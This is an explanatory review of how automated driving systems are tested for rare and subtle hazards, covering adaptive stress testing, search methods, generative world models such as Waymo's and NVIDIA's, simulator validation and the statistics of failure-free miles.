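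That speed-up excludes the runs needed to learn the distribution. In one experiment with lidar-based driving software, 100,000 runs from the learned distribution gave a standard error of 8.9 per million, compared with 14.1 for the same number of random runs. But learning the distribution had taken another 500,000 runs, and using all 600,000 for random sampling would have given a lower standard error, under 6 per million. For a camera-based system, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the method still produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

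Feng and colleagues achieved a much larger gain with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their network controls the surrounding vehicles, which mostly drive like the people in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile move, such as a sudden lane change, with a probability the network has learned. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on a related task because nearly all the training data showed uneventful driving. The researchers therefore discarded every time step at which a crash was not close, which was 99.3% of them in that task.

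On the two-lane highway, this reduced the number of runs needed from 190 million to about 91,000. The weighted crash rates, overall and by crash type, matched those from random sampling. The researchers also drove a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, on two test tracks while virtual vehicles interacted with it. They report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

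Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. Engineers run random scenarios, keep the most dangerous tenth, generate similar ones, and repeat the process with the new set. Six stages reach events with a probability of one in a million, because 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners at a long-established car company assessed 17 published testing methods. They said that their company already used techniques similar to subset simulation, and that scenarios with many parameters remain a serious problem for these methods.

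All these estimates depend on the model of normal traffic. If that model contains no fire hoses, then *P*(*x*) and the weight are both zero for every scene with a hose, so the estimated failure rate stays the same however many simulated hoses the car drives over.

### Adaptive stress testing

Sometimes a developer wants to know how the software is most likely to fail, rather than exactly how often. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls the car's simulated surroundings and tries to cause a failure while keeping their behaviour as ordinary as possible. Engineers first used the method on software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

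Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, brought the method to cars with a simple scene, in which a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph while one or two people cross. At each time step, the algorithm chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how much error to add to the car's sensor readings. The simulator moves the scene forward and reports whether there has been a collision. The algorithm then receives a reward:

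| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | 0 |
| Time runs out without a collision | −10,000, minus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian |
| Any earlier time step | −log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how unusual the chosen movements and sensor errors are |

The large penalty steers the algorithm toward collisions, and its distance term shows whether a failed attempt came close. The small penalties add up during each attempt, so the most ordinary sequence of events that ends in a collision gets the best total. After each attempt or batch of attempts, the algorithm adjusts its choices and tries again.

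Koren and colleagues compared two algorithms for finding failures. In the first scene, tree search, which explores branching sequences of choices, needed 491 million simulator steps, a figure that allows for 100 repeats. Deep reinforcement learning needed 800,000. With two pedestrians, tree search needed 1.6 billion steps and reinforcement learning needed one million. The gap was much smaller in the remaining scene, at 1.85 million against 800,000. There, the search showed that the driving software ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb. However, that software was a short car-following formula, far simpler than what a robotaxi runs.

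*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a variant that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Developers can use this variant to check whether an update has made anything worse.

### Evolutionary and Bayesian search

An evolutionary search works on a population of scenarios, each a list of values such as the car's route and the position, heading and planned actions of every other road user. The car's software drives through them all, and the algorithm keeps those with the best scores. It produces the next generation by combining parts of two lists, such as the cyclists from one scenario and the route from another, and by replacing a few values at random. After many generations, dangerous combinations become common.

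Bayesian search is more efficient when each run takes a lot of computing. After every run, a statistical model predicts the score of each untried scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then picks a scenario that the model predicts to be dangerous or whose score is very uncertain. If a car approaching at 40 km/h in dim light stopped too close to a hose, the algorithm might try 45 km/h in the same light, then a much darker street where it has no results. A few dozen runs may be enough for a handful of parameters, but with hundreds of parameters the model usually has too few results to predict anything useful.

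### Results on full driving software

Recent experiments use complete driving systems instead of formulas. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware and Baidu's Apollo in the open-source simulator CARLA, with 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the car. Even one car and five others can start in about 2.5 million billion arrangements on one of the simulator's maps.

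The PToP method chooses starting positions for road users unlike those it has already tried. A neural network predicts how dangerous each arrangement is, and the algorithm shifts the road users towards greater predicted danger while keeping them apart. A second algorithm steers them during the run, and the results are used to train the network further. The table shows the share of runs in which Apollo committed a violation. Each test consisted of 400 runs, with four repeats.

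| Method | Small town | Motorway | Countryside | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PToP | 23.1% | 18.3% | 30.1% | 19.8% |
| Evolutionary search (MOSAT) | 19.4% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% |
| Evolutionary search with reinforcement learning (GARL) | 18.1% | 15.0% | 24.6% | 17.9% |
| Gradient search from random starts (KING) | 21.0% | 15.2% | 26.1% | 17.1% |

PToP had the highest rate on every map. The headline improvement of "up to 27.68%" is relative, from 18.1% to 23.1%, and in the city PToP's advantage over the two evolutionary methods was not statistically significant. The high rates for all four methods are more striking than this improvement, but they come from testing open-source software in unusually hostile traffic and don't indicate how often a commercial robotaxi fails.

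Near misses are a good place to look for failures. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) forecast where the car could be a moment later to spot near misses in the CARLA simulator, then made small changes to the scene around each one. They found 129% more failures than a random approach and 38% more than an existing failure predictor, and found them 2.5 and 1.4 times faster, respectively. These speed-ups aren't comparable with the much larger, thousandfold ones for estimating crash rates, because a developer who only wants to find failures can stop long before knowing how common they are.

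The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study found most of the 17 methods relevant but saw obstacles to using them. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers could not freely modify, and several methods needed a long chain of separate tools. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods, because scenes and definitions of failure tend to differ from paper to paper.

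### Plausible, preventable and distinct failures

A search can return thousands of failures that are of little use to an engineer, some because they could hardly happen on a real road. Liang and colleagues showed 12 of their videos to 30 experienced drivers, who on average rated the realism of the surrounding traffic neutral or better in 11 of the 12. Some drivers complained that vehicles constantly changed lanes. The practitioners also doubted scenarios from methods that searched for any breach of a requirement without considering realism, and they questioned whether a real camera would ever record the pixel changes that one method used to mislead a driving network.

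The practitioners took another odd-looking attack more seriously, in which a specially designed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt made the software drive unsafely. Even an implausible scene like this may reveal a realistic fault. The practitioners had seen similar problems in their own work, where the system partly or completely missed people because the colour of their clothes blended into the background.

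Other failures are realistic but not preventable. In two of Koren and colleagues' three scenes, the pedestrian was to blame, and engineers could learn nothing from the collision about what to improve. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports 25 failures from a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

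They tried two remedies. The first counts a collision only if the car behaved improperly beforehand, according to a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). These rules require a proper response once the car is closer than a safe distance, which is calculated much as it is by the small lidar robot described earlier. In a scene with one pedestrian, every collision the search then found included improper driving, and in most the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time. The second remedy rewards failures whose paths differ from earlier ones. With it, the 25 results in the two-car scene became more varied. In four the car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, in six one car followed another too closely, and in 15 the pedestrian was at fault. This was an improvement, though the 15 results in which the pedestrian was at fault were still unhelpful.

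O'Kelly and colleagues object to assigning blame at all. They give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, and argue that no rule book can settle every such case. They would rank failures by probability instead. This avoids disputes about fault, but a common failure that no driver could prevent would still rank high. A more practical approach is to generate only scenes that a car can barely handle. One method that the practitioners judged highly valuable calculates these scenes from braking distance and acceleration. An example is a merge in which only prompt emergency braking avoids a collision.

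Even plausible, preventable failures may all have the same cause. Evolutionary searches are prone to this because offspring inherit their parents' features and the population gathers around a few successes. Liang and colleagues measure diversity by how far apart the starting positions of the road users are. On a scale from 0 to 1, PToP scores about 0.32 and the other methods about 0.29. But two scenes with very different starting positions may fail because of the same bug. The researchers suspect that Autoware's violation rate is high partly because of a known problem with detecting stopped or slow vehicles. If so, hundreds of violations may come from that one fault. The surest way to find out is to fix the fault, run the search again and count the remaining violations.

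### What the score leaves out

A search finds more of whatever raises its score, so small details in how the score is defined affect the results. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car. A vehicle alongside can get closer to the centre than one in front or behind, so their dangerous events included many sideswipes. The number of sideswipes reflected the shape of the car as well as the quality of the driving.

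A search guided by collisions will move away from a scene in which the car drives over a fire hose on an empty street, because nothing in it looks dangerous. Liang and colleagues define violations more broadly, to include crossing a solid line, running a red light, and standing still for more than 15 seconds when a feasible path exists. This could make the problem worse, because if the simulator does not treat the hose as an obstacle, the path across it counts as feasible. A car that waits for the firefighters would then commit a violation, while one that drives over the hose would not.

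RSS would not help either because, as Corso and colleagues explain, it classes an action as improper only when a collision is already imminent. Learned scores have the same weakness if their training data describe only movement. The network in PToP learns from distance, direction and closing speed, which work better than time to collision for cyclists and merging traffic but still do not indicate what an object is for.

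Some searches look for harm without a collision. One method in Song and colleagues' review searches for deadlocks, in which several autonomous vehicles wait for one another in a circle. The practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, though they thought deadlocks might become more relevant with many autonomous vehicles on the road. A search for deadlocks would still miss the case the San Francisco fire officer envisioned, where two cars side by side at a red light block a fire engine, because the cars are waiting for the light and not for each other.

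Engineers can also specify how the car's behaviour should change when the scene changes. A rule might say that a car which drives straight down an empty street must stop if an uncovered hose is added across the lane. The search then looks for versions of the scene in which the car does not stop. This can find failures that don't involve a collision, but someone has to write the rule. Song and colleagues describe a method of this type that compares two software versions, and the practitioners thought it could support their checks after an update.

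In *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024) tried to search directly for unknown unsafe scenarios. They scored each scenario by how critical and how unexpected it was, taking its probability into account. They applied this method to one intersection, using speeds and lane positions from recorded traffic. A search like this may find surprising combinations of ordinary driving, but it is unlikely to find an object such as a hose, because the probabilities come from what road users did during the recording.

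A language model that can interpret video might judge more than movement. A developer could show it each run and ask whether the car had hindered anyone. Language models' poor results on rating hazards, described earlier, are a reason for caution. Searching adds another problem, because a generator that tries thousands of scenes to get a bad verdict will find the model's mistakes as well as the car's. The developer would therefore need firefighters to check a sample of the verdicts, including some on runs that the model had passed.

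A purpose-built score is simpler when someone has already named the hazard. Following the earlier requirement, engineers could score the distance between the front wheels and the hose when the car stops, with a separate penalty for blocking a hydrant. The search could then vary speed, lighting and angle until the car stops less than three metres from the hose. For the double-parked van before the level crossing, the score could be the number of seconds the car stands on the track. A search can adjust the gap in oncoming traffic and the moment the queue forms far more finely than a covering array with five values per factor.

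### What the simulator can vary

A search cannot find a hazard that its generator cannot produce, however good its score. Koren and colleagues' search controls six numbers for each pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for sensor errors. PToP can place vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians anywhere on the map. Neither will produce a fire hose, or a police officer whose raised hand contradicts a green light, however many times it is run.

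Adding a hose to the simulator's stock of objects isn't enough, because the hose also has to look realistic in the simulated camera images and behave like a real one. To reproduce the incident in Austin, where a car backed over a hose, a search would need a hose that lies flat, swells while the car is on top of it and then holds the car in place. Engineers would have to build all of this before the first run, and they would probably do so only after hearing about Austin.

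## Generating situations no car has recorded

World models could save engineers much of the work of building a fire hose for a simulator. These generative AI models simulate surroundings that respond to the car's actions. An engineer would describe the street, the fire engine and the hose in a sentence, and the model would generate sensor data as the car drove through the scene. Several developers now have such models, but it is less clear how far they can trust a test in a scene that nobody has recorded.

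### From hand-built graphics to world models

The oldest simulators work like video games. Artists model the streets, vehicles and people, and the software calculates what a camera or lidar would register. CARLA, the open-source simulator used in several of the experiments described earlier, works this way. Engineers can put any object anywhere once an artist has built it, and they know its exact size and position. But the images look artificial, and driving software trained on real images may respond differently to them.

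Reconstruction starts from a recorded drive instead. In the most common method, Gaussian splatting, software fills a virtual street with small blurred ellipsoids and adjusts their position, shape, opacity and colour until they reproduce the recorded images. The colour of each pixel is

*C* = Σ *cᵢαᵢ* × (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *αᵢ*₋₁)

where *cᵢ* is the colour of the *i*-th ellipsoid along the line of sight and *αᵢ* is its opacity there. The remaining factors give the share of light that gets past the ellipsoids in front of it. *Apollo World* (2026), a technical report from Baidu, uses the same weights to simulate lidar. The result looks like the real street, which hand-built graphics rarely do, and engineers can add or move vehicles in it.

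Reconstruction breaks down far from the recorded path because the software has only made the colours in the formula add up correctly along the camera's lines of sight. Many arrangements of ellipsoids would meet that condition, and most of them look wrong from any other angle. If the simulated car moves two lanes to the left, the errors appear as blur, ghost images and floating fragments. The street behind a parked van may be missing because no camera recorded it.

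The chip maker NVIDIA measured this effect in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) by replaying the same simulated drives through a reconstruction and through its world model. The images were about equally realistic close to the recorded path, but farther away the reconstruction's images became much worse, while the world model's changed far less. A common test of reconstruction can miss this problem because it only checks frames from the recorded path. Baidu, for example, withheld every other frame of a recording and checked how well the software recreated them.

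A world model can fill in what no camera recorded because it has learned from many videos how scenes look and change. OmniDreams, a world model that NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving, starts from one image, a text prompt and a map that shows lanes as lines and road users as boxes. It generates a fraction of a second of video, the driving software responds, the simulator moves the car and updates the map, and the cycle repeats. OmniDreams can produce storms, walking pedestrians and other things that are hard to reconstruct, but it needs much more computing power than reconstruction does.

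Some developers combine reconstruction with generative models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), from the Chinese phone and car maker, uses a reconstruction to keep the geometry stable and a generative model to fill in the areas the recording missed.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its world model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The model is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D surroundings. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, which can include things a robotaxi may never meet, such as elephants. Waymo argues that this training lets its model produce situations the fleet has never observed, an advantage over simulators trained only on a developer's own driving data.

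Those videos contain no lidar data, which Waymo's cars use to measure distance. Waymo therefore trained the model further to generate lidar data for its own sensors along with the images. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that most generative driving models work mainly with images, so this is an advance. Waymo does not explain how it checked the generated lidar data for things its cars have never scanned. It can presumably compare generated and real lidar data for cars and pedestrians, but for an elephant the model has to extrapolate.

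Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the car's own driving, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the layout of the scene, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also use ordinary language to change the weather or time of day, or to create a whole scene.

The model can also convert video from a dashcam or phone into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic and factual option because the scene comes from real footage. Waymo's examples are scenic drives in Norway, Utah and California.

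The announcement lists 14 rare scenes. Five show extreme conditions: a tornado, a fire, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, snow on a street lined with palm trees, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Four show trouble with vehicles, such as a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The other five show an elephant, a lion, a longhorn, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Nearly all are conspicuous. The subtlest shows a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof, which is dangerous because the furniture might fall. None shows an emergency crew at work.

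Waymo does not report how many failures the model has revealed, whether any led to software changes, or how well simulated drives agree with real ones. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what the model can depict, but not of how much safer it has made the cars.

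### Why developers want generated scenes

Developers still have good reason to use world models, because some events are so rare that even a large fleet cannot collect examples. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, in an article on the British developer Wayve's world model GAIA-2, that a crash occurs about once every 535,000 miles in the US and that 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. That is about one collision with a tree every 840 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by the time of its announcement.

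Staging rare events on a closed course has limits. *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, from the Canadian self-driving truck developer Waabi, points out that people cannot repeat a staged manoeuvre exactly. A test site also has few kinds of vehicle and obstacle, and some situations are too dangerous to stage. A world model can generate the same dangerous scene for every software version, then change the light or the weather.

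World models can also help a developer prepare for a new city. Baidu simulates complete trips, such as several routes from a hotel at Hong Kong's airport, in which each decision affects the rest of the journey. A van that the car lets in at one junction may block its view at the next, which would not happen in separate short tests.

### How other developers' models compare

NVIDIA and Baidu have published far more technical detail than Waymo.

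| | Waymo World Model | OmniDreams | Apollo World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Simulated sensors | Cameras and lidar | Cameras | Ten cameras and four lidar sensors |
| Main controls | Car's driving, scene layout, text | Starting image, map with boxes, text | Goals and behaviour of road users, scene layout, text |
| Evidence from driving tests | Example videos | Ranking of four driving systems | Examples with Baidu's robotaxi software |

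If engineers paste an unusual object into OmniDreams' starting image, the object has no box on the map, and the conflict between image and map causes visual errors and inconsistent motion. NVIDIA trained another version with some moving objects' boxes removed at random, so that the model learned to continue an object's motion without a box. In NVIDIA's examples, unusual objects then moved plausibly. A fire hose would be a harder test, because a box drawn around a hose that runs diagonally across a street would cover most of the street.

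In Apollo World, a separate model controls how other road users move. It builds each movement from a set of 2,048 short segments per type of road user, which Baidu took from driving logs. The simulator checks each movement for faults such as collisions, leaving the drivable area or stalling, and switches to a conventional planner if it finds one. These checks keep ordinary traffic plausible, but at a fire they may correct realistic behaviour, such as a fire engine mounting the kerb or standing still across two lanes.

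Text prompts in Apollo World change how a scene looks but not what happens in it. A prompt for heavy rain makes the road reflective and reduces the number of points the lidar registers from it, because standing water reflects the beams away. This is useful for testing perception, but a separate vehicle model calculates how the car responds to its brakes. Unless engineers change that model too, the car will stop as quickly as on a dry road, and the test will not reproduce the failure of the small lidar robot described earlier, which braked too late in the rain.

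Simulated video can also become less realistic the longer it runs. NVIDIA split 20-second simulations into five-second parts and compared each with real video using Fréchet video distance (FVD), a statistical measure on which lower is better. Even with improved training, FVD rose from 95.5 in the first part to 268.4 in the last, though NVIDIA says the quality remains decent after several minutes. Duration matters for subtle cases because a car that blocks a fire crew often does harm by standing still for a long time.

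### Comparing simulated drives with real ones

A simulator that is easier than real driving gives developers false confidence, and one that adds problems that don't exist on the road wastes engineers' time on false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 76% tried to reduce the differences, but only 61 (26%) reported more than one family of measures, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour. Many methods may therefore make the images more realistic without anyone having shown that the car passes and fails the same tests in simulation as on the road.

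The most direct check is to run the same scene twice, once in reality and once in simulation. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how Waabi, the company she leads, does this. Its engineers recreate a recorded drive, let the same software version drive through the simulated copy and compare the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun prefers this to comparing overall statistics, such as the rate of hard braking, because the rates can match even when the causes differ. A truck might brake hard for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for scraps of tyre in reality.

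Waabi reports an average score of 99.7% and overstates the result by calling it "irrefutable evidence" that its simulator is faithful. The five published examples, which score from 99.0% to 99.8%, are lane changes, merges and an exit on a highway. Urtasun also does not say what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, an error of 0.3% over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, or half the three-metre gap in front of a fire hose in the earlier requirement.

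Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated where the differences between simulated and real driving come from. They drove a small model car round indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in three other ways: entirely in simulation, with the real car responding to simulated sensor data, and with simulated obstacles inserted into real sensor data. Differences in what the sensors registered affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it steered and accelerated. The third method came closest to reality and was the only one to reproduce the real failures. The result supports putting effort into sensor data, although tests of a model car on a track a few metres long are weak evidence about robotaxis.

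Developers can also check whether the car's perception software misses the same objects in real and generated images of the same scenes. NVIDIA ran a simpler test, using a standard vehicle detector on generated video and measuring how well the detections matched the boxes on the map. The average precision was 0.400 for the final version of OmniDreams and 0.378 for a slower version that NVIDIA had used to train it. Generated vehicles that were easier to detect than real ones would also raise the score, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the video is more realistic.

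Baidu compared the lidar points its model generated with those recorded in the same frames. For the fast version of the model, the mismatch was 0.333 metres on a measure based on the distance between nearest points, which is more than twice the thickness of a five-inch hose. That figure covers distances from 3 to 70 metres, so the error may be smaller near the car. A developer would need to know whether it is before using the model to test whether lidar can detect a hose.

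#### Ranking different driving systems

NVIDIA also tested whether OmniDreams would lead a developer to the same conclusions as another simulator. Four driving systems drove for 20 seconds through each of 501 scenes, first in a reconstruction and then in OmniDreams. The four systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by their rate of collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world.

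This evidence is limited because the reference was another simulator, a reconstruction of recorded drives, and because three of the four systems were the same model with four, two or one of its cameras, which made their order easy to predict. NVIDIA also counted incidents only when the car was within four metres of the recorded path. This limit made the reconstruction a fair reference, but it excluded the situations in which a world model is most useful.

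#### Realistic video, unrealistic response

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model that generates realistic-looking video also responds correctly to the car's instructions. They gave two openly available models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), the same 400 real scenes with instructions to perform manoeuvres such as turning or slowing down. Software then determined from each generated video what the car had actually done.

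| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Car carried out the instructed manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the instructed path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the instructed position | 8% | 28% |
| Time for which the average error stayed within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was slightly more realistic, but Epona followed instructions much better. Neither was accurate for long enough to test an ordinary stop, which takes about 3.8 seconds for a car at 50 km/h that responds after one second and then brakes at 5 m/s². Commercial models may do much better than these research models, but Waymo has not published comparable figures. Baidu writes in its report that developers still need a reliable way to distinguish the car's mistakes from unrealistic behaviour by the simulated traffic.

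### What regulators ask of a simulator

The European Union's 2022 rule includes criteria for assessing results from "virtual toolchains", the linked programs that make up a simulator. *Digital homologation*, by the simulation-tool vendor dSPACE, explains that developers must write a handbook covering the simulator's design, integration, calibration and validation. The UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex with similar requirements. The worldwide rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 require credible test methods, such as simulation combined with track and road tests, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

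None of this guidance was written for tornadoes. Oefinger and colleagues observe that established methods for showing that a simulator is credible assume an independent reality to compare it with. They found no such method adapted to generative world models, so they proposed five levels of evidence. The right-hand column of the table below applies these levels to a hose.

| Level | What the developer shows | For the fire hose |
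|---|---|---|
| 0 | The video looks realistic | The hose keeps its shape and place from frame to frame |
| 1 | The scene responds to the car's driving | The hose gets closer sooner if the car does not brake |
| 2 | The model is valid within declared limits, and the developer can detect and reject scenes outside them | Hose scenes are inside the limits, or the developer discards them |
| 3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the car caused a failure | They can distinguish a missed hose from a badly generated one |
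| 4 | Within the limits, simulated results predict real ones | Software that stops for the simulated hose also stops for a real one on a track |

Level 2 conflicts with the reason for using a world model, because the model's limits depend on its training data and a situation that no car has recorded may well lie outside them. The European Commission took a similar position in April 2026, in a proposed explanation of the draft UN regulation. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), virtual tests would be expected to stay within the simulator's scope and capability.

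The car's mistakes are also likely to fall outside what a world model has learned to simulate. Most driving recordings show competent people driving normally, so the model learns little about what follows when someone does something unusual. It may have learned from many videos of cars stopping near fire engines but from very few of cars driving over a charged hose. If the software under test drives over the hose, the model has little basis for generating what happens next.

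### Flood water and other missing facts

Waymo's flooded cul-de-sac illustrates the difficulty. Waymo issued a recall over flooding in 2026. A model trained on video can learn how flood water reflects the sky and ripples round a tyre, but depth is harder to learn because brown water 10 centimetres deep can look the same as water 60 centimetres deep. A car might drive safely through the shallower water but stall or float in the deeper water. A generated video could show the car getting through simply because people more often film cars that do.

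Engineers cannot usually look up the water's depth either. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 publications on world models. Of the 163 that described a working model, only 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or physical quantities while the model was running. In a hand-built simulator, somebody has to enter a depth, and the software can calculate its effect. The water may look less convincing, but engineers know what depth they are testing.

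World models can therefore help a developer test whether the car recognises flood water and stops before it, since the answer depends mainly on how the water appears to the sensors. Even for this test, the lidar data have to be right. World models are a poor way to find out what happens once the car is in the water. Similarly, a generated scene can test whether the car stops for the hose, but not whether the hose would burst or how long the crew would be without water.

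Developers can stage some situations their cars have never met, though not a tornado, and check the generated versions against the real ones. For example, they can lay a hose across a test track, or flood a section of it to a known depth, and compare the sensor data with the generated data. Researchers at Mercedes-Benz and its partners have built digital copies of proving grounds in Germany and Sweden to compare virtual and real test drives, according to the programme of the June 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo. If the generated hose and shallow flood are accurate, a developer has some reason to trust the model with a longer hose or a different street.

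Wayve is trying to gather that kind of evidence. Its GAIA-3 model, announced in December 2025, is meant for evaluating cars as well as generating video. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that, according to Wayve, simulated tests closely mirror real driving and the company now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. The article does not give the original number. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project that EVMagz describes as testing whether such models are good enough for formal safety evaluation.

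### Who writes the prompts

A world model generates a scene with an elephant because someone asked for one. Spectacular scenes are easy to think of and make good announcement videos, but they may be less useful for finding failures, since an elephant or a sofa in the fast lane is easy to detect. An engineer is less likely to ask for a subtler hazard, such as a fire hose filled with water.

Prompts for subtle cases have to come from the methods described earlier. A hazard analysis might suggest a scene in which an officer's hand signal contradicts a green light. Driving logs might show that delivery vans often stop just before a certain level crossing. An engineer could then use Waymo's layout control to add a queue beyond the rails. A firefighter could supply details that make a scene realistic, such as an empty hose that fills while the car waits beside it. As with any scenario, someone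 also has to specify what the car should do.

Waymo's conversion of ordinary video may be the most promising feature for this purpose. Fire engines and police officers carry cameras, and their footage already shows hoses, flares, hand signals and robotaxis in the wrong place. A developer could ask a fire department for recordings of awkward scenes, turn them into tests, and check each test against the real event. The engineers would not have to invent fire scenes or ask firefighters to guess what a car might misunderstand.

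## Estimating how many hazards remain unfound

Developers can collect situations from hazard analyses, driving logs and firefighters, but they cannot tell from the list what is missing. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Gansch and Adee of Bosch use the term ontological uncertainty for cases where engineers don't know that their model of the road leaves out something relevant. They argue that this uncertainty never disappears on open streets and that an estimate of it should inform the decision to release a car. Several statistical methods could produce this estimate, but subtle cases tend to violate the methods' assumptions.

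### What clean miles can show

The simplest evidence is a long drive in which a certain event, such as a fatal crash, never happened. Suppose that fatal crashes occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*). The 95% upper limit on *r* is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

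e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

After a million clean miles, a developer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above three per million miles.

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash every 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. A test that allows for one fatal crash would need about 470 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026. Even if they had had no fatal crashes, the upper limit on their fatal crash rate would have been 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, the engineer Philip Koopman (2018) also assumed one critical mishap every 100 million miles, and estimated that testing would require three to ten times that distance, or up to a billion miles.

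The result also depends on which human drivers the developer uses as the benchmark. Koopman (2024) notes that the death rate per mile varies by a factor of 3.4 between US states, and that 60-year-old drivers are about 3.5 times as safe as 16-year-olds. If the benchmark drivers were 3.4 times safer than average, the fleet would need to drive about a billion miles without a death.

The limit covers fatal crashes from every cause, including hazards that nobody has listed, which is a major advantage over a scenario library. But it does not cover other harm, such as a fire crew losing its water supply.

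Software updates weaken the inference because the formula assumes a constant rate. Koopman (2025) warns in a mailing-list post (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that every update and every change in the cars' surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week needs 75 weeks to reach 300 million. If its developer updated the software four weeks ago and counts only the miles since then, the fleet has 16 million miles without a fatal crash and an upper limit of about 19 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

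Discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict if the update changed very little, but keeping them all assumes that it made nothing worse. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian methods as a middle way. The developer starts with a stated degree of confidence in the car and revises it as miles accumulate, so the result is only as reliable as the reasons for that initial confidence.

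### From an acceptance criterion to required driving

ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set a target for road testing. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but gives no numerical limits for unknown hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). The developer has to choose an acceptance criterion, which is the highest rate of harm it considers tolerable, and work out how much driving would show that the car meets it.

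Betschinske and colleagues explain the steps with the standard's own example, an emergency brake that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The developer first chooses a benchmark, here the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers. Dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions gives the average distance between them. A safety factor can make the criterion stricter. The required distance is then

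*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

where *A* is the acceptable rate and *α* is the probability that a system worse than the criterion passes by luck.

Suppose that human drivers have one rear-end collision every 2 million miles and the developer applies a safety factor of two. The criterion is then at most one instance of needless braking per 4 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets it, the car has to drive 12 million miles without braking needlessly. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. At 63% confidence, 4 million miles would be enough, while 99% would take more than 18 million.

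If the car brakes needlessly even once, it fails the test. Engineers may have to modify it, and they must restart the test from zero miles. They cannot add more miles to the failed test, because that would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

The developer repeats the calculation for each hazardous behaviour it has identified, so unidentified behaviours get no target. Even when a firefighter has told the developer about hoses, the first step is difficult because there seem to be no statistics on how far people drive for each fire hose they run over.

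### Ways to reduce the driving

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the required distance. One is to split the rate of a hazardous behaviour into two parts that are easier to measure:

rate of behaviour = rate of triggering condition × probability of the behaviour under that condition

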